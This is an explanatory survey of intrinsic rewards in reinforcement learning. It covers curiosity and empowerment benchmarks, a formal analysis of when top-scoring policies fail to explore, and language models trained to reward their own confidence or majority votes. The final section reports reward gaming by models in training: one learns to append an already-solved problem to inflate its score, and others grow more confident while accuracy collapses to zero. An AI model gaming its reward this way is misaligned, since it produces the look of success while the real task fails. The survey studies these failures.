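| Simpler goal | Gain | More elaborate goal | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
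| Prediction error | +17.7 | Prediction error with inverse-dynamics features | +12.8 |
| Prediction error | +17.7 | C-TeC, which compares the present with likely futures | +0.8 |
| Disagreement | +19.8 | MAX, a finer measure of disagreement | +18.0 |
| Disagreement | +19.8 | CIG, which also discounts repetition within a plan | +10.7 |
| RND | +20.1 | Never Give Up | +23.8 |
| A variant of APT | −1.7 | Proto-RL | +25.8 |

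Elaborate versions of curiosity mostly didn't help, except for Never Give Up and Proto-RL. Inverse-dynamics features were useful when the alternative was raw pixels, but a world model already represents the situation compactly, so they may add little. The comparison with APT is a little unfair to it, because Keller and colleagues replaced its usual method of learning features. They also warn that the goals differ in their settings as well as in complexity.

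Proto-RL, an entropy goal, has the highest gain in the table, although Keller and colleagues' main finding is that curiosity is the strongest family. They ranked all 24 goals in six settings, converted the ranks to a scale from 0 to 100, and averaged the best four members of each family, using the kind of world model that suited them best. Curiosity scored 83, entropy 65 and competency 53. This method favours curiosity over entropy, because it counts only the best four of nine curiosity goals but all four entropy goals, including the weak ones. Competency came last even though its best four were picked from 11 goals, so its low position is more convincing than curiosity's lead over entropy.

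### When more imagination makes learning worse

Imagined practice uses no steps in the real environment, so Keller and colleagues tested whether it is best to do as much of it as possible. They gave task policies 5,000, 50,000 or 500,000 training updates in a fixed world model, then let them practise in the real environment.

For the walker with images, more imagination improved both the zero-shot score and the score after practice. In Craftax, going from 5,000 to 50,000 updates raised the zero-shot score but lowered the score after practice. At 500,000 updates, the zero-shot score stopped improving and the score after practice fell considerably further.

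Their explanation is that the model predicts familiar situations well but is poor at predicting the transitions that lead to further achievements. A policy that trains for a long time in such a model becomes better at the familiar part of the game and more likely to stay there, so it collects less of the experience that would correct the model. For instance, an agent might become excellent at gathering wood in a model trained on very few examples of making a pickaxe.

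So a zero-shot score doesn't show how well a world model supports further learning. But the model may not be the only cause. A network that has trained for a long time on one thing can be slow to change, and the policies with 500,000 updates had been training since the exploration phase, while the others started fresh.

### The 2021 benchmark and what solved it

Laskin and colleagues had already compared eight goals from the same three families in 2021, in an agent without a world model. With body positions as input, the entropy goals APT and ProtoRL scored highest after two million steps of pretraining. With images, prediction error with inverse-dynamics features scored highest. Competency goals did worse overall than the other two families. Most scores were 20 to 50 per cent lower with images than with body positions.

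The ranking also changed with the length of pretraining. After only 100,000 steps, APS, which combines skills with even coverage, scored highest on all four tasks for the four-legged robot. It scored 664 on walking, and the next best method scored 265.

A year later, Rajeswar, Mazzaglia and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning Benchmark from Pixels*, ran the image version of the benchmark with a world-model agent, an earlier version of Dreamer. Each agent had 100,000 steps of practice on the task:

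| Pretraining | World model | Improved adaptation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | No | 17.7% |
| None | Yes | No | 28.2% |
| Disagreement | No | No | 39.0% |
| Disagreement | Yes | No | 76.6% |
| Disagreement | Yes | Yes | 88.9% |
| A different curiosity goal | Yes | Yes | 93.6% |

When both agents had disagreement as their goal, the one with a world model scored almost twice as high as the one without. Changing the goal in the last row added less than five points. An agent without a world model carries over a policy and value estimates learned for the intrinsic reward, which may be useless for the task. A world model describes how the body moves, which doesn't depend on the reward.

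The improved adaptation includes planning ahead in the world model while practising, and it requires someone to know what kind of task is coming. Rajeswar and colleagues kept the exploration policy for the walker and the four-legged robot, where rewards are frequent, but discarded it for the robot arm, where a policy that keeps moving away from the start can miss the target. Pretraining with competency goals or random actions worked better for the arm than curiosity or entropy goals, which worked better for the other two.

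### Rankings in generated environments

These benchmarks use only a handful of environments, which makes it hard to tell why a ranking changes. Gruaz and colleagues wrote a program that generates mazes with chosen properties. Most of the mazes had 100 states, with four rooms joined by corridors. A room could be a sink, with many one-way routes leading in, or a source, with many leading out. A room could also be random, meaning that actions there sometimes took the agent somewhere unintended.

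They tested novelty (−ln p, as above), surprise, information gain, empowerment, the maximum occupancy principle, and a reward for reaching places that are hard to reach from elsewhere. They measured how many states an agent discovered, how accurate its model became, and how evenly it spread its visits across states.

Across 135 types of maze, information gain was best on average for discovery and accuracy, and novelty was best for visiting states evenly. The order could reverse in individual types of maze. In one set, the states formed a straight line with many routes back to a sink. Novelty was among the best rewards there, because an agent seeking information tries every untested action, and many of those lead back to the sink. When the states branched like a tree, novelty was one of the worst for discovery and accuracy, because an agent that heads for rarely visited states can leave some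 actions untested and miss the branches behind them.

The agent explored badly everywhere when its goal was empowerment. Its model initially gives an untried action an equal probability of leading to any of the 100 states. In a place where the agent has tried nothing, all its actions therefore have the same predicted result, and its estimated empowerment is zero. As a result, the agent stayed where it already knew its way around, which was usually the sink. When Gruaz and colleagues gave it a correct model, it spent most of its time in the source room, where it had the most options. Earlier work on empowerment usually assumed that the agent knew its environment, so this result is evidence against using empowerment to explore, but not against using it to seek control.

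An equal mix of novelty and information gain scored close to the best on all three measures in nearly all the mazes. It also helped agents find task rewards. Information gain worked best when the reward was there from the start or when the agent was told where a new one had appeared. Novelty worked best when a reward appeared later without notice. A 3:1 mix of information gain and novelty did well in all three cases.

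"Close to the best" means close to the best of the six rewards, because nobody computed what a perfect explorer would achieve. The agents also had perfect memory and could tell exactly which state they were in.

### Combining curiosity with control

*From Curiosity to Competence* (Mantiuk, Zhou and Wu, 2025) tested what happens when exploration is dangerous. Its grid world has lava, which ends the episode, and ice, on which the agent slips at random. A simple agent that knew its position and direction explored for 10,000 steps. With information gain as its goal, it discovered the most but often slid from the ice into the lava. With empowerment as its goal, it never left its starting place, so it never died. When the two rewards were added together, the agent explored most of the grid and avoided the ice after learning to recognise it, which gave a better ratio of discoveries to deaths.

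Combining rewards helped less in a DreamerV3 agent that had to learn from images. Mantiuk and colleagues also trained this agent in four simpler kinds of world and then gave it a task in a new layout of the same kind. Novelty and information gain prepared it better for predictable worlds, while empowerment prepared it better for random ones. In a predictable world the empowerment agent settled in an open area, but when walls or balls moved at random it had to keep moving to stay in control. The combined rewards generally did at least as well as either reward alone.

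Of all the goals, novelty unexpectedly gave the agent the least varied observations. The agent counted how often it had met each internal state of its world model, but those states kept changing as the model learned, so familiar squares kept earning a novelty reward. Information gain had a similar problem because Mantiuk and colleagues measured it, in DreamerV3, by how much a new observation changed the model's estimate of the current situation. A randomly moving wall changes that estimate every time, even if the agent has already learned that walls move at random, so the agent kept watching the walls.

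### Whether any single goal is general

No goal in these studies is the best choice in every environment. Prediction error, disagreement and RND are still fairly general, because they need no new formula for each task and usually help an agent that has a good world model. Someone who knows little about the task could reasonably start with one of these three, or with Never Give Up if the observations are images and the task has many stages.

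The mix of novelty and information gain is the best candidate for a stronger kind of generality, because the same weights worked in many different mazes. But both parts were easy to compute in those mazes, and Mantiuk and colleagues found that each can fail once an agent has to learn its own description of the world. Keller and colleagues' 24 goals don't include this mix, so it's unclear whether it would beat 51 per cent in Craftax.

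## A formal case in which the best-scoring policy does not explore

When an agent explores badly, its goal may not reward exploration, or the agent may have failed to learn the behaviour that the goal rewards. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) rules out the second explanation by working out mathematically which policies earn the most intrinsic reward in very small invented environments, then checking whether those policies explore. In the paper's main example, the best-scoring policies for three familiar goals do not explore.

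### The alarm machine

In the example, a machine has an alarm, a display and three buttons. The alarm rings once after an unknown delay, or never. One button is for inspecting and two are for playing, and the agent's first press fixes the mode permanently.

If the agent inspects, the display shows a digit that reveals whether the alarm will ever ring, but not when, and then goes dark. If the agent plays, the display stays on but never shows whether the alarm will ring. Each of the two play buttons produces its own digit, in a colour chosen by coin toss. After the first press, display steps alternate with alarm steps, and the agent can notice the alarm whether it chose to inspect or play.

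The agent knows all these rules but not when, or whether, the alarm will ring. Each possibility counts as one "world". The agent initially assigns a probability of 1/2 to the alarm never ringing, 1/4 to it ringing at the first alarm step, 1/8 to it ringing at the second, and so on.

An agent that plays sees much more variety, but the display can't teach it anything, because the agent already knows the rule behind it.

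### Imitation as a test of exploration

Viteri and colleagues compare policies by their histories, the records of what the agent did and observed. One policy explores at least as well as another if someone who doesn't know which world the agent is in could turn the first policy's history into a convincing imitation of the second's.

An inspector's history passes this test, because you can use it to imitate a player's history by copying the alarm observations and generating the display's output from the known rule. But you can't use a player's history to imitate an inspector's. Suppose the alarm has been silent for 1,000 steps. An inspector would have read "no" at the start if the alarm will never ring, and "yes" if it will ring later. The player's history is the same in both cases, so you can only guess what the inspector would have read.

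In symbols, a decoder G is a rule, possibly a random one, for turning one history into another. The error in imitating a target T from a history E is

δ(E, T) = min over decoders G of [max over worlds of d(G(E), T)]

Here d is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities that two distributions assign to each outcome. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no outcomes in common. If the right answer is "yes" and the decoder gives "yes" and "no" a probability of 0.5 each, the distance is ½(|0.5 − 1| + |0.5 − 0|) = 0.5.

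Policy π explores at least as well as policy ρ if, for every length n,

δ(π's history after t steps, ρ's history after n steps) → 0 as t grows

So π may take longer than ρ, but the imitation must become arbitrarily accurate. In the alarm machine, an agent that inspects with probability s has an error of (1 − s)/2 in imitating an inspector, however long it waits.

This is a reasonable definition of exploration because it limits how much missing evidence can worsen a decision. If someone uses the imitation instead of the real history to make a decision with payoffs between 0 and 1, the expected payoff falls by at most the error. But the definition covers only evidence, so it doesn't account for an inspector being unable to turn the display back on, even if the inspector can imitate what it would have shown.

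### Three goals that lead the agent to play

The count bonus is 1/√n when the agent sees an observation for the nth time. Pseudo-counts reduce to this bonus with the simple model used here. After inspection, a dark display and a silent alarm produce the same observation, so nearly every step adds to a single count. Over 100 steps, an inspector can earn at most 20.6, while an agent that keeps pressing one play button earns at least 25.2. For every finite length of 64 steps or more, all the best policies play. Over unlimited time, the total is infinite for every policy, so the bonus cannot be used to rank them.

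Rewarding the agent for surprise, which is −log₂ of the probability it gave to its observation, also leads it to play. At startup, inspecting and playing both earn 2 bits on average. An inspector gets 1 bit for the answer and 1 for the random colour, and a player gets 2 bits for a random digit and colour. After that, the player earns another bit from the colour at every display step, while the inspector earns nothing from the dark display. The player is also less sure about the alarm, so it gets more surprise there too, averaging 0.81 bits at the first alarm step against the inspector's 0.5. This is the noisy-TV problem, and it occurs here even though the agent already predicts the noise as well as possible.

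Empowerment is 1 bit at a display step if the display is on, because the agent can choose between two digits. It is zero at a display step if the display is dark, and at every alarm step. A player therefore averages half a bit per step in the long run, and an inspector gets nothing after startup. These values correctly reflect the player's greater control, but control over the display doesn't provide evidence about the alarm.

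### Information gain

Information gain is the reduction in uncertainty about which world the agent is in:

information gain = H(beliefs before) − H(beliefs after)

where H is entropy and the beliefs are the probabilities that the agent gives to each world. A single observation can make an agent less certain, so the gain can be negative, but its expected value never is. The colour of the digit changes no beliefs and earns nothing.

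In the alarm machine, the agent's initial beliefs have an entropy of 2 bits. The expected gains work out as follows:

| First press | Startup | First alarm step | Second alarm step | Third alarm step | Total over all time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspect | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 2.00 |
| Play | 0 | 0.81 | 0.49 | 0.29 | 2.00 |

The inspector gets its information sooner, so inspecting is the best policy for any discount factor below 1. Without discounting, inspecting and playing score the same.

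The two policies can gain the same 2 bits, even though the player can never imitate the inspector, because the gain is averaged over worlds. After ten silent alarm steps, the player gives the alarm only a 1 in 1,025 chance of ever ringing, and on average it ends up almost certain and almost always right. Viteri and colleagues' test uses the worst world instead of the average, and for every finite history there is a world where the alarm rings just after that history ends.

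This weakens the alarm machine as a counterexample. If the errors were averaged over worlds by their probability, a player would lose only time in the long run. However, the objection can be answered by changing the machine so that playing also mutes the alarm. A player would then never learn anything about the alarm, yet surprise, empowerment and, over long periods, the count bonus would still favour playing.

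### Three bits slowly or four at once

Information gain is one way to reward a change in beliefs. Other rewards add up how far each probability moved. In a second example, there are sixteen equally likely worlds, one for each string of four bits. The agent's first action determines whether it sees all four bits at once, or sees the first three one at a time and never sees the fourth.

Take the absolute change, the sum of |new probability − old probability| over all worlds. When the agent learns all four bits at once, one world rises from 1/16 to 1 and fifteen fall from 1/16 to 0, which gives 15/16 + 15/16 = 1.875. When it learns one bit, half the remaining worlds double in probability and the other half fall to 0, which gives exactly 1. Three bits in turn therefore earn 3. These are the totals for four such rewards:

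| Reward | Four bits at once | Three bits in turn |
|---|---|---|
| Information gain | 4 | 3 |
| Squared change in each probability (Brier) | 0.94 | 0.44 |
| Absolute change in each probability | 1.88 | 3 |
| Squared change in the square root of each probability (Hellinger) | 1.50 | 1.76 |

With the last two rewards, the best policy gives up the fourth bit. It still does with a discount factor of 0.9, where the absolute changes add up to 2.71.

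On average, the total reward from information gain or the Brier reward depends only on the agent's beliefs at the start and at the end. The totals for the other two rewards also depend on the beliefs in between. An agent with the absolute reward can earn at most 2 from one update, however much it learns, so it earns more by spreading its learning over several updates.

All sixteen worlds are equally likely, so this failure doesn't depend on an unlikely one. Both rewards also lead to inspection in the alarm machine, so passing one such test is weak evidence of passing the next.

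### Path occupancy, state coverage and skills

Viteri and colleagues use separate environments for three more goals because these goals score the states an agent visits. In each environment, an unknown bit determines where one action leads, and the agent can't go back after its first move. They score each policy by its reward in the worst world.

In the path occupancy case, the agent can either read the bit, which takes it to one of two places depending on the bit's value, or move at random to one of two other places. The reward gives equal weight to varied actions and varied results (β = 1). The bit is fixed in a given world, so there are three possible destinations. The reward is highest when all three are equally likely, so the agent reads the bit only a third of the time. Its error in imitating an agent that always reads is (1 − ⅓)/2, or ⅓. If only varied actions counted (β = 0), it would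 read half the time.

In the state-coverage case, a test moves the agent left or right depending on the bit, while a random move sends it left or right by coin toss. In any given world, the test always leads to the same side, while random moves reach both sides across many runs. Random moves therefore give higher entropy, so the best-scoring policy never tests. In a single run, though, the agent visits only the start and one other place either way, so random moves increase coverage only across repeated runs, which the agent never gets.

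In the skill-learning example, the DIAYN agent receives one of two labels in each run and can read the bit or walk to one of two marked places. The places it visits must identify its label, so at most one skill can involve reading the bit. The agent therefore reads the bit in at most half of its runs. Its skills are perfectly distinguishable, which is DIAYN's aim, but the states that distinguish them needn't reveal anything about the world.

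A weaker result holds for compression progress, a relative of learning progress that rewards an agent for finding shorter descriptions of its past experience. One of two buttons reveals the unknown bit and the other gives a random bit. For any description language the designer fixes in advance, the buttons can be wired so that at least one top-scoring policy presses the random button. Other top-scoring policies may press the informative one, and the result may not hold if the agent also knows the wiring.

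Viteri and colleagues designed these environments to make the goals fail. The failures prove that maximising the goals doesn't guarantee exploration, but they aren't evidence of how often the goals fail in ordinary environments.

### When information gain is enough

Without discounting, a policy that explores strictly better than another always has a strictly higher total information gain, provided the number of possible worlds is finite and the agent gives each one a nonzero probability. The same is true of the Brier reward.

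The proof uses the fact that a small average error limits the worst error. If the least likely world has probability a and the average error is ε, no world's error can exceed ε/a. With four equally likely worlds, an average error of 0.01 means at most 0.04 in any one of them. The alarm machine has infinitely many worlds with probabilities that shrink towards zero, so there is no such limit. (Viteri and colleagues extend the guarantee to some infinite sets of worlds under extra conditions.)

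The guarantee also requires that the agent not discount. Suppose one button reveals one bit now and nothing afterwards, while another reveals two bits after ten steps. With a discount factor of 0.9, the two bits are worth 2 × 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.70, so the agent wrongly takes the single bit, although discounting led it to the right choice in the alarm machine.

Even a perfect goal can't always produce complete exploration. If an environment lets an agent read only one of two unknown bits, every policy leaves at least one bit unread.

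### A score without a general method of computation

Viteri and colleagues also construct a score that rewards every strict improvement in exploration, even with infinitely many worlds. They list a sequence of experiments that approximates everything an agent could do in the environment. The score is

J = 1 − (w₁ℓ₁ + w₂ℓ₂ + w₃ℓ₃ + …)

where ℓⱼ is the policy's eventual error in imitating the jth experiment, and the weights w are positive and add up to 1.

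The score is essentially their criterion turned into a number, so it isn't surprising that the two agree. Computing the score also requires a list of the possible worlds and how each responds to every action, so an agent can't do it from its own observations alone. An intrinsic reward in Belikov's sense would have to be computable from those observations.

No general method can compute the score for every policy. A policy could run some program in the background and reveal an unknown bit only when the program stops. If the program stops, the policy eventually explores as well as one that reveals the bit immediately, and if it never stops, the policy is no better than one that waits forever. Anyone who could compute the score accurately for every such policy could therefore tell whether any given program ever stops, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936. The score may still be computable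 in restricted cases.

A finite version did reasonably well in a small numerical study. It used 22 sets of four or eight possible worlds, in which exact planning was feasible. For each set, Viteri and colleagues chose one three-step policy by each of six methods and used those six policies as references. They then counted the sets in which a policy's history could imitate all six references with an error of at most 0.02:

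| How the policy was chosen | 3 steps | 4 steps | 5 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information gain | 1 | 5 | 8 |
| Brier reward | 1 | 6 | 10 |
| Count bonus | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Random actions | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Lowest average imitation error | 1 | 4 | 14 |
| Lowest worst imitation error | 1 | 4 | 16 |

At five steps, the policies chosen for low imitation error are clearly ahead, and the count bonus is barely better than random actions. At four steps, the Brier reward is ahead. An earlier test on ten sets of worlds instead measured success at guessing facts about the world. In that test, a policy chosen for low imitation error never beat the Brier reward and lost to it five times. Viteri and colleagues designed the later analysis after looking at its cases, and they don't claim that their score is better in general.

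The results don't cover learning. A real agent might explore well while it is still looking for the best policy, but evidence from that training doesn't bear on these results. AI systems contributed to the preprint's proofs, experiments and writing. They also wrote versions of the proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check them. Such a check confirms the reasoning, but not that the formulas match the methods other researchers published.

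### Knowledge-seeking agents

The idea of an agent that maximises information gain is older. In *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments*, Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013) defined an agent whose only goal is to learn as much as possible about an unknown world. They focus on the case where the possible worlds are all those a computer program could simulate, including random ones, and simpler programs start with a higher probability. They prove that the agent learns to predict even the results of actions it doesn't take, and that it doesn't treat noise as information. It also avoids traps it could never leave, presumably because a trapped agent has little more to learn.

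Orseau had earlier proposed agents that seek observations they consider improbable. Aslanides, Leike and Hutter (2017) explain in *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* that this amounts to seeking knowledge if the possible worlds contain no randomness. Otherwise the agent may seek out noise, as the surprise-seeking agent does in the alarm machine.

Orseau and colleagues' guarantee covers what the agent can still do, while Viteri and colleagues also count the opportunities it has already lost. In the four-bit example, an agent that learned only three bits satisfies Orseau and colleagues' guarantee, because none of the actions still open to it reveals the fourth bit and it can predict all their results. But it can't predict what the other first action would have shown.

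These agents are models of ideal behaviour and are far too computationally demanding to build. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows that even for a limited lifetime, nearly optimal versions are only "limit computable", meaning that an algorithm can keep revising its answer and will eventually get it right, but nobody can tell when it has.

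Information gain can also help an agent pursue task reward. AIXI, an ideal agent that maximises task reward over all computable worlds, explores too little to guarantee that it will eventually perform well. Aslanides and colleagues describe a variant, BayesExp, that pursues task reward until the expected information gain rises above a threshold, then explores for a while. With these bursts of exploration, its average performance approaches the best possible.

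### Guarantees for agents that can start again

The permanent losses in Viteri and colleagues' examples come from first moves the agent can't undo. The agent in *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2020) returns to the start after every episode of H steps. It first explores without any reward, then uses only the recorded data to find good policies for whatever task rewards it is given.

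For each state and each step of the episode, the algorithm sets an artificial reward of 1 point for being in that state at that step, and uses an existing learning algorithm to find policies for reaching it. The agent then collects data by following policies picked at random from all those found. It estimates from the data where each action leads, and uses those estimates to plan for the real rewards.

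The agent can ignore states that are nearly impossible to reach, because even a large reward there would hardly change the average. An example is a state that the best policy for getting there reaches once in a million episodes. For the other states, Jin and colleagues prove that the data cover every action often enough for the agent to get within ε of the best possible total reward, with high probability. This holds for any number of task rewards, even if someone chooses them after seeing the agent's earlier results.

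Ignoring constants and logarithms, the number of episodes needed with S states and A actions is

- SAH²/ε² if the agent knows the reward beforehand
- at least S²AH²/ε² in the hardest environments if it doesn't

With 100 states, four actions, ten steps and ε = 0.1, an agent needs about 4 million episodes if it knows the task and a minimum of about 400 million if it doesn't. Not knowing the task therefore multiplies the number of episodes by the number of states. The number proven to be enough for the paper's own algorithm grows faster with episode length than this minimum does.

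Being able to start again also changes the case for state coverage, because an agent with many episodes could try both actions in the three-place example and learn the bit. Jin and colleagues show that a policy with the highest possible state entropy would give coverage similar to their own method's. But the known algorithm only approximates such a policy, and the number of episodes it needs to be accurate enough grows with S⁵.

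Later algorithms need fewer episodes. *Nearly Minimax Optimal Reward-free Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes one by Ménard and colleagues that uses a bonus of 1/n instead of the usual 1/√n. A bonus that shrinks this fast can lead to too little exploration when there is also a task reward, but without a task reward presumably nothing outweighs the bonus, so the agent keeps exploring.

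## Language models rewarded for their own confidence

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, picking each from a probability distribution over its whole vocabulary. To train a model to reason, researchers usually let it attempt problems and reward the attempts that reach the known answer or, for code, pass tests. People have to supply those answers and tests, which is expensive and sometimes impossible. Several methods from 2025 replace the check with a signal from the model itself, such as how sure it was of its words or how often its attempts agree. These signals are intrinsic goals too, since the same formula works for any problem, but they reward the model for being predictable.

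### Self-certainty

Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, call their method Intuitor. Its reward is self-certainty, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from uniform. For a vocabulary of V tokens with probabilities p₁ to p_V, the self-certainty at one position is

c = −(1/V) × [ln(Vp₁) + ln(Vp₂) + … + ln(Vp_V)]

and the reward for an answer is the average of c over all its tokens. With a vocabulary of only four tokens, c is 0 if all four are equally likely, 0.43 if the probabilities are 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, and 2.08 if they are 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01. Whether the answer is right doesn't enter into it.

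Training repeats these steps:

1. The model writes several answers to a problem, seven in the main experiments.
2. The program computes the self-certainty of each answer.
3. It subtracts the group's average and divides by the standard deviation, so scores of 14, 16 and 18 become −1, 0 and 1.
4. It makes above-average answers more likely and below-average answers less likely, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model.
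5. The updated model answers new problems, and the program scores those answers with the updated model's own probabilities.

Apart from the self-certainty scores, this is a standard algorithm called GRPO, which normally uses checked answers. Zhao and colleagues could therefore change the reward and keep everything else the same. They trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, on 7,500 problems from the MATH dataset. The scores below are percentages. GSM8K and MATH500 test mathematics, and the other two test code:

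| Reward during training | GSM8K | MATH500 | LiveCodeBench | CRUXEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 67.3 | 54.4 | 9.3 | 23.6 |
| Checked answers | 82.6 | 63.6 | 8.5 | 34.1 |
| Majority vote | 82.0 | 63.6 | 8.6 | 29.9 |
| Self-certainty | 79.2 | 61.2 | 15.3 | 41.6 |

On mathematics, Intuitor was two to three points behind training with checked answers here, despite the abstract's claim that the two perform equally well. Its advantage on code is more striking, because the model was trained only on mathematics, but that advantage mostly disappears in other models. On LiveCodeBench, the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 scored 19.0 per cent with self-certainty and 20.0 with checked answers, and OLMo-2, a model from another developer, scored 2.8 with either. The advantage also depends on the penalty in step 4, without which the 3-billion-parameter model scored only 8.1 on LiveCodeBench.

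Better reasoning explains only part of the improvement. The smallest model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, went from 0.2 to 71.1 per cent on GSM8K, but before training it had answered chat-style prompts with repetitive nonsense. It presumably knew a good deal of arithmetic already and had to learn to answer coherently.

### Entropy and majority votes

*Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (Prabhudesai, Chen and colleagues, 2025) rewards low entropy instead. The reward is minus the entropy of the model's probabilities at each position, in nats, averaged over the answer. In the four-token example, it rises from −1.39 for equal probabilities to −0.94 and then −0.17. It cannot exceed 0, whereas self-certainty has no upper limit.

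They trained on the test problems themselves, without the answers, except on GSM8K, which has a separate training set. To see how much of the gain came from formatting, they also trained models on a reward for putting the answer in the required form. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 11.0 per cent on the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, a hard high-school competition. It reached 15.6 per cent with the formatting reward and 27.0 per cent with the entropy reward. On GSM8K, where it already scored 90.6 per cent, the two rewards made almost no difference.

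They also reran Intuitor and majority voting on the same model. Averaged over five benchmarks, the entropy reward scored 57.7 per cent, majority voting 55.9 and Intuitor 55.5. The untrained model averages 50.2. Rewards assigned by coin toss reached 52.8, the same average as the formatting reward, so about a third of the improvement doesn't require a meaningful reward. (Zhao and colleagues found that random rewards badly damaged Qwen2.5-3B, so this may depend on how well the model already follows instructions.)

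Majority voting uses only the model's answers, not its probabilities. *TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduced test-time reinforcement learning, in which the model answers each test question 64 times. The most common answer serves as the label, and each attempt earns a reward of 1 if it matches the label and 0 otherwise. The model is then trained on 32 of the attempts.

With this reward, Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved from 12.9 to 40.2 per cent on AIME 2024 and from 46.7 to 83.4 on MATH-500. On MATH-500 it did nearly as well as a model trained on the same questions with the true answers. However, its score on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, fell from 29.1 to 27.7.

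After training, a smaller model scored more than 20 points higher than its own majority votes would have scored before training. The labels can improve along with the model because it votes again after every update.

### Why agreement can teach anything

A model's confidence is some evidence that its answer is right. *Improving reasoning at inference time via uncertainty minimisation* (2026) compared complete solutions from several models and found that correct solutions had higher self-certainty from the earliest steps. If a model reaches the right answer in 40 per cent of its attempts and the rest are spread over many different wrong answers, rewarding the most common answer trains it towards the right one.

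He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, work out how fast this would happen. If p is the probability of the majority answer, one full update changes it to

p′ = p·e^(1/β) / (p·e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

where β is the strength of the penalty for changing the model. With β = 1, a probability of 0.40 becomes 0.64, then 0.83, then 0.93. Real updates go only part of the way, but as long as the majority answer stays the same, they end with the model giving that answer every time. The formula is identical if the answer is wrong. He and colleagues call this sharpening, because training amplifies preferences the model already has.

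Suppose five of eight attempts make the same mistake, two are right and one makes a different mistake. The five get a reward of 1 and the other three get 0. After step 3 of the training loop, the shared mistake has a score of +0.72, while both right answers have −1.21. The update makes the shared mistake more common, so it will probably win the next vote by a larger margin.

Collecting more attempts doesn't help if the model's most likely answer is wrong. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, separate this bias from chance variation in which attempts are sampled. Their method reduces the harm from chance by making smaller changes to the model where the vote is unreliable, and it matched or beat the strongest competing method in 24 of 30 settings. But they point out that the bias generally can't be identified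 without outside supervision.

Zuo and colleagues explain why voting worked on AIME even though only 37 per cent of the initial labels were right. The wrong answers were so scattered that the most common answer made up only 16.6 per cent of the total. Most wrong attempts therefore disagreed with the label, even when the label was also wrong, and correctly earned 0. Overall, 92 per cent of the rewards were accurate.

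That figure makes the rewards look more useful than they are. If a model gets about 13 per cent of its attempts right, giving every attempt a reward of 0 would also be roughly 87 per cent accurate, but the model would learn nothing from it. When the label for a question is wrong, training encourages only a wrong answer.

He et al. tested sharpening directly by training Qwen3-1.7B-Base on each of 25 problems separately, with a reward for confidence. On 22 problems, the model only became more confident in its initial answer. Its answer changed from wrong to right on two problems and from right to wrong on one.

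Training on problems that the model kept getting wrong could still correct its answers to other problems. In six such runs, two problems outside the training data went from wrong to right. He and colleagues suggest that sharpening carries over to problems where confidence and correctness agree. But the same two problems had already flipped to right in the first experiment, so they were easy cases.

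### When confidence keeps rising and accuracy doesn't

A model can also become more confident without preferring better answers. *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example in which an answer can begin in three ways, with probabilities of 80, 19 and 1 per cent. Only the second beginning leads to a correct answer. The model is most confident in the text that follows the rarest beginning, less confident after the correct one and least confident after the most common one. Training on self-certainty first shifts the model from the most common beginning to the correct one, whose probability rises to 51.5 per cent. Further training shifts it to the rarest beginning, and the probability of a correct answer falls towards zero while self-certainty keeps growing.

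Real models can go through the same rise and fall. When Lu and colleagues reran Intuitor on Qwen3-1.7B, accuracy on held-out MATH validation problems fell from 73.43 per cent at step 30 to zero at step 80, while average self-certainty rose from 55.03 to 61.54. Accuracy also fell to zero in their run on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct.

Five different rewards produced the same pattern in experiments by He and colleagues, which matters because they were testing a rival method. Majority voting at first matched or beat training with checked answers, but accuracy then fell while the reward kept rising. Changing the settings mostly changed when accuracy fell. Even with the most stable settings they could find, the model collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or four passes through the data.

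How a model fails depends on the reward formula. Multiplying the probabilities of all the tokens favours short answers, because ten tokens with a probability of 0.9 each give 0.35 and a hundred give 0.00003. Rewarding low average entropy favours repetition. If an answer averages 0.5 nats, adding an equally long stretch of near-certain repetition cuts the average to about 0.25. Self-certainty and majority voting degraded most slowly in these tests and didn't collapse within one pass through the data, so Intuitor's quick collapse on Qwen3-1.7B was probably due partly to the settings.

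A similar decline occurs in training on code. In *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026), answers under the confidence rewards shrank from about 7,300 tokens at step 10 to between 731 and 1,049 at step 100. They stayed at about 5,300 tokens when the reward came from checking the answers. The shorter answers were more repetitive and contained less reasoning. The paper concludes that confidence rewards are useful early in training but can't sustain it.

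Zhao and colleagues had also seen collapses. When a frozen copy of the original model scored the answers, the model in training learned to add a second problem it had already solved to its answers, which raised its score but ruined its accuracy. Scoring with the current model prevented this in their tests. But their first attempt with larger models also collapsed, and they had to simplify the prompt, lower the learning rate and collect more answers per problem.

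Rewarding confidence still has some uses despite collapse. He and colleagues report that training on small datasets keeps the changes to the model local, even when all its initial answers are wrong. This may be why TTRL did well on benchmarks with a few dozen or a few hundred questions.

### Selective feedback

The remedy that Lu and colleagues proposed in October 2026, SIF, makes it harder to earn a reward. It keeps self-certainty as the raw signal but doesn't rely on the average:

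1. Sort the tokens of each answer from most to least certain.
2. Average the self-certainty in ten windows of 100 tokens, spread evenly along this ranking.
3. Count one answer as beating another if it is ahead in at least eight of the ten windows.
4. Give a reward of 1 to an answer that beats at least three-quarters of the other answers to the same problem, and 0 to the rest.

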